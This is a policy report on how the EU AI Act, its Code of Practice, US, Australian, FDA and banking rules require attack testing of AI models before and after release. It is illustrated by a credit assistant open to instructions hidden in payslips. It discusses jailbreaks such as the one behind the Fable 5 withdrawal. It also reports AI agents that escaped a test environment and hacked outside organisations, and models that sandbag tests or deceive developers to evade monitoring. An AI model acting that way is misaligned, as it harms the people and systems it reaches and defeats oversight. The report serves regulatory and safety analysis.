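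Computing power is easy to measure, but the contest that Zou and colleagues studied suggests that it is a poor predictor of how easily an attacker can trick a model. If the credit assistant's vendor chose a smaller model, Article 55 would not apply, although the same payslip might trick that model just as easily.

### What Article 55 requires

As set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a copy of the law published by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, the developer must:

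- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing";
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical equipment it runs on.

These duties began in August 2025. The Commission's AI Office could enforce them from 2026 for new models, but only from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

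The article doesn't mention a second round of attack testing, so a developer could argue that one is enough. *Recital 114* weakens this argument. It calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release, which implies that some may come later, and it says that developers should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks". But a recital isn't binding on its own, and continuous assessment could mean reading reports instead of attacking the model.

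### Assessment before release

The Code of Practice is much more specific. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, describe a full risk assessment that signatories promise to complete before releasing a model:

1. Identify the systemic risks.
2. Analyse each risk, partly by testing the model.
3. Decide whether the risks are acceptable.
4. If they are not, add safeguards and repeat the process.

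Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and manipulation of large populations or powerful people. Each signatory must also look for other risks, such as those to privacy.

The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. For example, the developer might write that its reasoning would fail if someone published a jailbreak that reliably produced instructions for making a pathogen.

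Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The developer can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if an early search found no qualified evaluators. The Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

### Dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards

A developer needs to test whether its model could help someone do serious harm and, with different tests, whether its safeguards would stop that person.

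To measure dangerous capabilities, testers try to get the model's best performance, often from a version with few or no safeguards. They might ask it to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The Code requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the criminals they are worried about, and to reduce the risk that the model recognises the test and deliberately performs badly.

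Testers measure safeguards by attacking the protected model with jailbreaks or by training it further to remove its refusals. The Code requires state-of-the-art techniques, so a fixed list of old attacks should not be enough. This improves on the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which let a vendor choose easy attacks.

The amount of safeguard testing depends on how much the developer relies on safeguards. If a model could not help someone make a weapon even with its safeguards removed, a jailbreak adds little danger. But if it could, the case for releasing it may depend almost entirely on its refusals and filters.

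Safeguard test results can become outdated faster than capability test results. A new jailbreak can defeat a model's safeguards on the day it is published. An unchanged model's capabilities stay much the same, although better tools or prompts may reveal more of them. Developers should therefore retest safeguards more often than capabilities, but the Code does not set a separate timetable for safeguard tests.

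A third kind of test protects the model from theft. The Code calls for "frequent red-teaming" of the developer's networks and buildings, as appropriate to the risk. This is the closest the Code comes to requiring continuous attack testing, but it does not test the model's resistance to jailbreaks.

### Duties after release

The Code's promises cover five of the six kinds of duty.

| Duty | What signatories promise | Main limit |
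|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Gather information on the model's abilities and effects for as long as it is on the market | The developer chooses the methods |
| Incident reporting | Send a first report within 2 to 15 days | Only serious incidents count |
| Change-triggered retest | Repeat the assessment before releasing a change that undermines the old one | The developer judges whether it does |
| Threat-triggered retest | Repeat the assessment when outside developments undermine the old one | No fixed deadline |
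| Scheduled retest | Repeat the assessment and update the Model Report every six months for the developer's most capable models | Unchanged models are exempt |
| Continuous testing | None | Outside evaluators may attack the model, but nobody has to |

When a developer repeats an assessment under the six-month rule, it may reuse any earlier results that are still appropriate, so it may not have to run new tests. The rule doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, behaviour and access to tools have stayed the same, even if attackers have found new jailbreaks in that time. The developer must also review its general safety procedures every 12 months, but it can do this without testing a model.

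Between full assessments, developers run lighter, often automated evaluations at "trigger points" they choose themselves. A trigger point might be a date, a certain amount of extra training or the model's release to more users, so these evaluations can be either scheduled or change-triggered retests. They don't have to include attacks or meet the Code's standards for full evaluations, but a worrying result can lead to a full assessment.

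Monitoring can include some attack testing. The Code's examples of monitoring include reading public forums, collecting user complaints and offering bug bounties, which pay people who report weaknesses. Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model is no riskier than one already assessed.

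The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow its rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Without the ban on retaliation, researchers might worry that a company would sue them for breaking its terms of use. The Code doesn't guarantee researchers the time or money they need to do the work.

#### Incident deadlines

The developer must submit a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report can be incomplete, but the developer must add information at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident. The final report is due within 60 days after the developer has done so.

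The five-day deadline would have helped in the Medicare case if the breach counted as serious. Counting from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August, 24 days before it emailed the Australian government. But the report would have gone to the AI Office, which would then have had to warn Australia.

### Who signed and what signing changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

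Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission says this reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. However, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Following a harmonised standard would put a developer in a stronger legal position, because it would be presumed to comply.

Developers that don't sign the Code have the same duties under Article 55. Until they can follow a harmonised standard, they must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". A non-signatory could propose a different testing schedule, but it would have to explain why that schedule is adequate. The Commission would probably compare the proposal with the Code, so the Code may influence non-signatories too.

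### The AI Office's power to test models

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce these rules against any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

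The AI Office can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can test only if the developer's answers to formal questions were not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Neither condition requires a change to the model, so a newly published jailbreak could be enough.

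*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for much more access than an ordinary customer has, including access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the servers that host the model. The European Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of the tests. Otherwise, the developer could read the test prompts and train the model to handle them, so that it would pass a later test without becoming safer.

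In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

There is a good theoretical case for such powers. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a vendor that controls most of the evidence about its own product. The vendor produces the paperwork that buyers require but does too little to reduce harm. In the paper's invented example, the chance of harm is 37% when customers find it hard to switch vendors and 27% when switching is easier. Adding strong independent audits reduces the chance of harm to zero.

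Those numbers depend on assumptions, including that auditors' evidence leads to penalties. The AI Office has no duty to test any model, let alone regularly. If developers think an inspection is unlikely, the Office's power to inspect will do little to change their behaviour.

### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, some about safety and others about copyright.

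Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the AI Office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The office is therefore asking about models after their release as well as before it.

The Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked into outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). An OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. If the answers are also insufficient, the Office will have grounds to test the models itself.

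Some lawyers argue that these incidents fall under Article 2(8), which exempts work before release. The wording supports this reading if the models were unreleased. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an escape from a laboratory test would be hard to classify as that.

The Commission can reply that Article 55 covers systemic risks from "the development" of a model as well as its sale. The Code also treats different versions as one model, so work on a new version of a released model may fall outside the exemption. This argument is reasonable, but a court could reject it, since a voluntary code cannot extend the law. Amending the Act would be better, because an escaped agent can do the same damage before release as after.

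In September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any recall, fine or test of its own under these powers.

### Industry objections

Companies object to the cost of regulation, the risk to trade secrets and the effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a survey, commissioned by a trade association, that put the average cost of delays caused by regulation at €94,000 to €322,000 a year per European technology start-up. These figures are of little use for judging the cost of Article 55, because it covers only a small number of developers with very large training budgets.

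The concern about secrets is more serious, because a model's weights can take years of expensive work to produce and each person with access is another way they could be stolen. The rules require outside experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols, but enforcing a contract after a theft would not undo it.

Testing models inside an encrypted computing environment may help. Google DeepMind and several partners ran a pilot of this in August 2026, in which the evaluators never saw the model's weights and the developer never saw the test prompts. But the pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and now outdated model, and the method would suit adaptive attack testing only if both sides agreed to release the model's responses during the test.

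More than 30 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed an open letter in July 2026 warning that restrictions on open-weight models would concentrate AI in a few companies. They also argued that openness improves safety because users can inspect the models. This is partly true, but being able to inspect a model doesn't mean anyone will test it thoroughly.

Neither Article 55 nor the Code bans open weights. The Code lets developers give evaluators access through a public download, and it drops the duty to protect weights from theft once they are public. But safeguards must still be strong enough for the way the developer releases the model. That is hard when a model has dangerous capabilities, anyone can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

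### The updated model and the new attack

In Event A, the developer of the credit assistant's model releases an update. A developer that signed the Code must finish a new assessment before the release if the update materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Further training or new tools can have this effect. Assessing the risks before release is better than waiting for problems to appear in use, but the developer decides whether the change is material. A series of small updates could also avoid a full assessment, unless the developer's own trigger points account for their combined effect.

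The assessment may not help the credit assistant. If the new version is no better at biology or hacking but more likely to follow instructions in documents, the developer could correctly conclude that systemic risk has not increased, even though the assistant has become much easier to attack. The vendor, which has its own duties under the high-risk rules, would have to run its own tests to discover this.

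For Event B, suppose first that the newly published attack is a jailbreak that gets the model to help with pathogens. The developer would have reason to think its safeguards no longer work as its Model Report describes, so it would have to reassess the risk and update the report, even though the model had not changed. This is the clearest case in the EU's AI rules of a new threat triggering a retest. But the Code's only deadline for this is "within a reasonable amount of time", which could leave criminals weeks to use the jailbreak.

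If the published attack instead hides instructions in payslips, the Code probably doesn't require a retest, even though the attack could spread to many products and developers are supposed to consider privacy under the Code. A systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and weaker models also follow hidden instructions. A retest might be required if the attack could turn thousands of capable agents into hacking tools. But if the harm is a bad loan or a leak at one bank, the developer has no clear duty under Article 55 to try the attack.

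## Frontier model rules in the United States and Australia

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 55, the EU's attack-testing rule for the most capable models. California and New York have laws on such models, but they mainly require developers to publish a safety plan and follow it. The federal government gets early access to some models under a voluntary arrangement whose terms it has not published. In June 2026, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after launch because of a newly reported jailbreak, although neither model had changed. Australia is still planning its rules.

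### Who the state laws cover

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed an amended version on 27 March 2026 that closely tracks California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

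The Californian and New York statutes share most of their definitions (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025; New York State Senate, bill text). A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the EU's. The heaviest duties fall on *large frontier developers*, those whose combined revenue with affiliated companies exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

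The credit assistant's vendor and the bank fall outside both laws because neither has trained a model of that size. The company that hosts the model may be covered, but mostly for *catastrophic risk*. This is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. An instruction hidden in a payslip would normally fall far short of this threshold.

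### Publishing a plan and following it

A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework has to cover how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reduces that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft.

Neither law requires a specific test or mentions attack testing. A developer would almost certainly have to assess its models to write a compliant framework, but it chooses the method. It must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part in its assessments, and it may report that none did. Californian lawmakers considered requiring third-party audits but left the requirement out, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations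 (RAISE Act)* reports that New York also dropped mandatory audits.

The laws turn a developer's promises into legal duties. If a large developer promises in its framework to attack its model's safeguards every month, and again within a week of any serious new jailbreak, it could be fined for missing a month. If a company that signed the EU's Code of Practice copied its retesting promises into its framework, California's attorney general could enforce them.

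This also gives developers a reason to promise little. A promise to "review safeguards as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. A developer can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The states may also find it hard to learn when a developer breaks a promise, since no auditor checks. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, but MultiState notes that New York left out whistleblower protections. The fines are also small. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3% of its annual revenue. Smaller companies that train frontier models have duties too, but both states' main penalties apply only to large developers.

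### Releases, changes and incidents

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| New or substantially modified model | Publish a transparency report before or at release; large developers add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments | Same |
| Framework | Large developers review it at least once a year | Same |
| Risk from the developer's own use of its models | Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
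| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of determining that it happened, or of having good reason to believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours | Same |
| Maximum fine for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

The developer can publish the transparency report on the same day it releases the model, which leaves outsiders no time to check the report before people start using the model. The developer may also leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, if it describes what it removed and why.

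When the credit assistant's hosted model is updated (Event A), the model's developer must publish a new report only if the update is a substantial modification, and the developer's own framework explains how it decides this. The vendor would learn from the report about the model's intended uses and restrictions, and perhaps about its ability to help with weapons. The report need not cover whether the new version follows hidden instructions more readily than the old one.

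The yearly review covers only the framework, so a developer could complete it without changing the framework or testing the model. The three-monthly summaries cover "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a developer that has made no new assessment might have nothing to summarise. Neither law therefore requires scheduled retests, or explicitly requires a retest when researchers publish a new attack (Event B). Neither law covers the bank's new mailbox (Event C).

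A leak of customer records (Event D) would almost certainly not be a *critical safety incident*. The definition covers:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or after a loss of control of the model;
- a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

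The last item is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal probably would not have qualified under any of the items, so New York's 72-hour deadline would not have applied no matter how quickly OpenAI had found it.

Incident reports also reach few of the people who could use them. Both laws exempt them from public disclosure requests and provide for yearly anonymised summaries instead. The states may pass a report to other government bodies, but they have no duty to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

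New York has two extra powers. From 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and nobody has to judge the model's safety. The regulator may also add reporting and publication requirements. It could perhaps ask developers to publish how often they attack their released models, which would reveal those that never do, but this power does not appear to let it require the attacks themselves.

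### Federal pressure on the state laws

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes the order's conflict with New York's law, which the governor signed just over a week later.

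The order did not suspend either law. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order. A federal statute could override both laws. SB 53 explicitly gives way to federal law, and to some federal contracts with developers when it strictly conflicts with them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's separate standard is in tension with the administration's efforts to promote a single federal law.

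Both states can let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's, if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict. A federal law that abolished the state rules without replacing them would be much worse for security, because developers would no longer have a legal duty to keep the promises in their frameworks.

### Early access for the federal government

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed another executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

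The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The public release may come much later. The government can also help choose the partners, so that organizations such as banks or power companies can fix their software before criminals have a tool that finds its flaws.

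The order doesn't require developers to test a model again after release. The benchmark measures what a model can do, and the order doesn't mention tests of safeguards.

The public cannot check how any of this works. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it. In mid-October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Keeping a hacking benchmark secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do badly on it, but that reason doesn't apply to basic facts such as which companies take part, how long a review lasts and what happens if a model fails.

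### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Before launch, Fable 5 went through far more attack testing than any state law requires. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, the UK's AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards and found no universal jailbreak.

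On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

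The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, an instance of Event B at the level of the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that their method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could release a new model. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but the argument is sound, though limited, because a rule against any jailbreak would have banned every system in AISI's December 2025 report.

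The government also had some reason to be cautious. A first report shows only what the researchers tried, and someone who worked on the same method for another month might have reached the model's more dangerous abilities. Pausing access while testers check this makes sense if the pause is short and limited to the risk. Blocking users by nationality was a poor way to limit access, because American criminals can use a jailbreak too.

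Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and each were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

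The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

A new attack led to a withdrawal, a repair and a government retest within three weeks. No AI law required any of these steps, and another developer whose model had the same weakness could not know whether to expect the same treatment.

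### Approval in practice

The United States does not formally require approval before launch. The June executive order explicitly bars reading its frontier model provisions as authority for mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

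The Commerce Department relied on export controls instead. These rules restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and can treat a transfer to a foreigner inside the country as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog considers it a stretch to apply them to a hosted model, because users receive the model's answers and the department itself holds that potential access alone does not count as a release. The government could in principle have listed the model itself as a controlled item, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. Anthropic disputed the order but complied with it, so apparently no court had to decide the matter.

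A developer may refuse a voluntary review, but it now knows that the government can take its product off the market within days. Companies seem to be responding to that risk. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). For the few models that worry the government, the voluntary system is close to requiring approval before launch.

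Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. Those features make an approval system useful. The missing threshold matters most for attacks discovered after launch. If the government had stated before launch which kinds of jailbreak would justify withdrawing the model, testers could have looked for them, and Anthropic and the government could have compared the Amazon report with an agreed standard.

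Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed a standard for scoring jailbreaks. Each jailbreak would be scored on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily somebody can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The scores would help a developer decide what to fix first, but they suit the credit assistant less well. A payslip that makes the assistant leak records gives the attacker no new hacking ability, so it could score low on the first measure however much it harmed the bank's customers.

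Most of the security work that continues after launch depends on Anthropic's own promises. The company has promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. It is also setting up round-the-clock monitoring of the channels where people report jailbreaks, and a programme through which researchers can submit them. Together these measures come close to a threat-triggered retest, but they apply only to Anthropic, which can drop them whenever it chooses. If Anthropic wrote them into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California could fine it for breaking them.

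### Amodei's proposed statute

In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute set out a fair and transparent process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined broader legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

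The resident evaluators could do the most for security after launch, if their work included models already on sale. They could try a newly published jailbreak on the day it appeared, without first negotiating access. Outside testing would help in the same way only if the law required testers to return after release. The power to block training and the waiting period control how companies build new models, so they would not protect existing models from new attacks.

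David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The worry is reasonable because a company with billions in revenue can afford permanent evaluators more easily than a new competitor can, and rules modelled on what Anthropic already does would cost Anthropic least.

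Lawmakers can address part of this objection by exempting smaller companies, as SB 53 does for its heaviest duties. Keeping the evaluators independent is harder once they work inside a company every day. They would need an employer other than the company, a pass mark that the company did not set, and the right to report a failure to the government. Without these protections, the objection would be largely right, because the public would be relying on tests that the company could influence.

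### Australia's plans

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a national approach to AI regulation on 15 July 2026, before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. Its centrepiece is a set of Australian Standards for AI, which Albanese called "clear, consistent and mandatory", according to Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*. The government also created an Office of AI in the prime minister's department, and signalled that companies would have to meet conditions to enter the Australian market, as Clayton Utz's *From Principles to Power Points* explains. A parliamentary committee on AI followed on 20 August. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists cyber security among the areas of law where the government may make AI-specific reforms.

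The safety law planned for 2027 is meant to cover independent evaluations and rapid notice of incidents. As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published a bill, so developers have no new duty yet, and none of the four events would trigger one.

A bill could easily repeat the gaps in the American laws, for example by requiring an independent evaluation only before release. The simplest remedy would be to require the developer to repeat the relevant tests within a fixed period after a credible attack becomes public.

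The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. If Australia copied California's definition, OpenAI could probably breach another government portal without having to tell anyone. A better definition would include any unauthorised access to an outside computer system by a developer's model, even if no one is harmed and the model is not on sale. New York's rule for when the reporting period begins is also worth copying, because a developer with good reason to believe an incident has happened cannot delay its report until it finishes investigating.

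## How medical device and banking rules handle testing after approval

Regulators of medical devices and banks dealt with changing software long before any state passed a law on frontier models. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without seeking approval again. In the EU, most of the largest banks must let testers attack their live systems at least once every three years, without the knowledge of nearly all their staff.

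No other law discussed here describes attack testing of live systems in such detail, and the tests can include the credit assistant. In the United States, by contrast, the main guidance on banks' models has excluded generative AI, which produces text or images, since April 2026.

### Changes the FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer that significantly changes an authorised medical device normally has to apply to the FDA again. This is awkward for AI, because developers often retrain a model as they collect more data. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the manufacturer make preapproved changes instead of seeking a separate authorisation for each significant one, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts:

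- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and releasing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. Applicants can submit a plan through any of the three main routes to the US market, including those for devices similar to existing products and for the riskiest devices.

A hypothetical program looks for bleeding in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the top of the doctor's list. It works with one brand of scanner, and the company that makes it wants to add two more. Its plan names the two brands and says the company will retrain the program on scans from each. The company will then test the new version on 400 scans with confirmed bleeds, none of them used in training, and release it only if the company can be 95% confident that the program finds at least 90% of bleeds. The plan also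 sets a similar limit for false alarms.

Suppose the new version finds 380 of the 400 bleeds, or 95%. The 95% interval runs from about 92% to 97%, so the company can release the update without a new application. If the new version had found only 365, the interval would have started at about 88%, and the company would have had to keep the old version.

The plan would not cover a version that also looks for tumours. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that only some types of change are suitable for a plan, and these do not include changing what the device is for. Even a third brand of scanner would fall outside this plan, because the company didn't describe it. For a change outside the plan, the company follows the ordinary rules to work out whether it needs a new application. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical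 Devices* (2025) notes that the FDA's guidance includes a flowchart for such decisions.

The EU AI Act also exempts planned changes, but the credit assistant's vendor would assess its own plan, whereas the FDA can reject a vague one. This makes the American approach safer, though it takes up the regulator's time and requires staff who understand machine learning. The difference is smaller for medical AI, because many medical devices in the EU already need an outside assessment.

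A change control plan has two weaknesses as a security measure. First, it permits changes but does not require them, so a manufacturer that never updates its device still complies. Second, a new attack on an unchanged device (Event B) has no effect on the plan.

The other weakness is that a fixed test can become outdated. A set of 400 scans stays useful year after year because bleeds don't change to avoid detection, but attackers do, so a fixed list of hidden instructions would be a weak test for the credit assistant. A better plan would commit the vendor to searching for new attacks before each update, for example by having skilled testers spend 100 hours adapting their attacks to the assistant's defences. The FDA's approach could accommodate this because the regulator reviews the test method as well as the pass mark.

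### Monitoring and repair after sale

Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, requires a company that applies to sell a "cyber device" to submit a plan for handling vulnerabilities that appear after sale. The plan must show how the company will "monitor, identify, and address" them within a reasonable time. Cyber devices contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack.

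According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the plan must also cover exploits, which are working methods of attack, and a procedure for coordinated disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and the company publishes it after having a chance to fix it. The statute also requires companies to supply updates, which may follow a regular schedule for ordinary vulnerabilities but must come as soon as possible for critical ones.

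The discovery of a weakness triggers these duties, even if the device hasn't changed. If researchers showed that a few altered pixels could hide a bleed from the scan program, the company would have to find out whether its product was affected and deal with the problem, which is close to a requirement to retest when a new threat appears.

Section 524B doesn't explicitly require companies to look for unknown weaknesses by attacking their own devices. A company could argue that it "identifies" vulnerabilities by reading researchers' reports. The FDA's separate guidance on device cybersecurity recommends, but doesn't require, security tests at regular intervals after release, such as once a year.

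The law also leaves out many older devices. It does not apply to applications that companies submitted before 29 March 2023, unless the company later makes a change that needs a new FDA review. A change under an approved plan needs no new review, so it wouldn't bring an older device under the law. The AI Act has a similar gap for older systems, so both laws can exempt the products with the oldest defences.

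### Yearly tests at EU banks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since January 2025. It is meant to keep banks, insurers, payment companies and most other financial firms running through computer failures and attacks.

Article 24 in Advisera's *Full Text of DORA Regulation* requires all but the smallest firms to maintain a "sound and comprehensive" testing programme to find weaknesses and fix them promptly. At least once a year, these firms must test every computer system that supports a *critical or important function*, meaning one whose failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or ability to obey the law. The testers must be independent but can be the firm's own employees.

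Lending is probably a critical function at a bank that depends on income from loans. If the credit assistant supports lending, DORA requires the bank to test it every year. DORA doesn't exclude AI, so the requirement applies whether or not a system uses a language model.

But the bank can largely choose which test to run. DORA lists penetration tests alongside milder methods such as questionnaires, code reviews and automated scans. A bank could scan the credit assistant's code every January and never test how the assistant responds to a payslip containing a hidden instruction. A supervisor would have a good argument against this, because DORA requires tests to be appropriate and to account for changing risks. But the supervisor would first have to notice that the chosen test could not find the assistant's main weakness.

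### A threat-led test, step by step

For selected firms, DORA also requires a much harder test, the *threat-led penetration test*, in which testers study the criminals or spies who might attack the firm and then imitate them. Article 26 requires this test at least every three years, though a supervisor may ask for it more or less often (Springlex, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, 2022).

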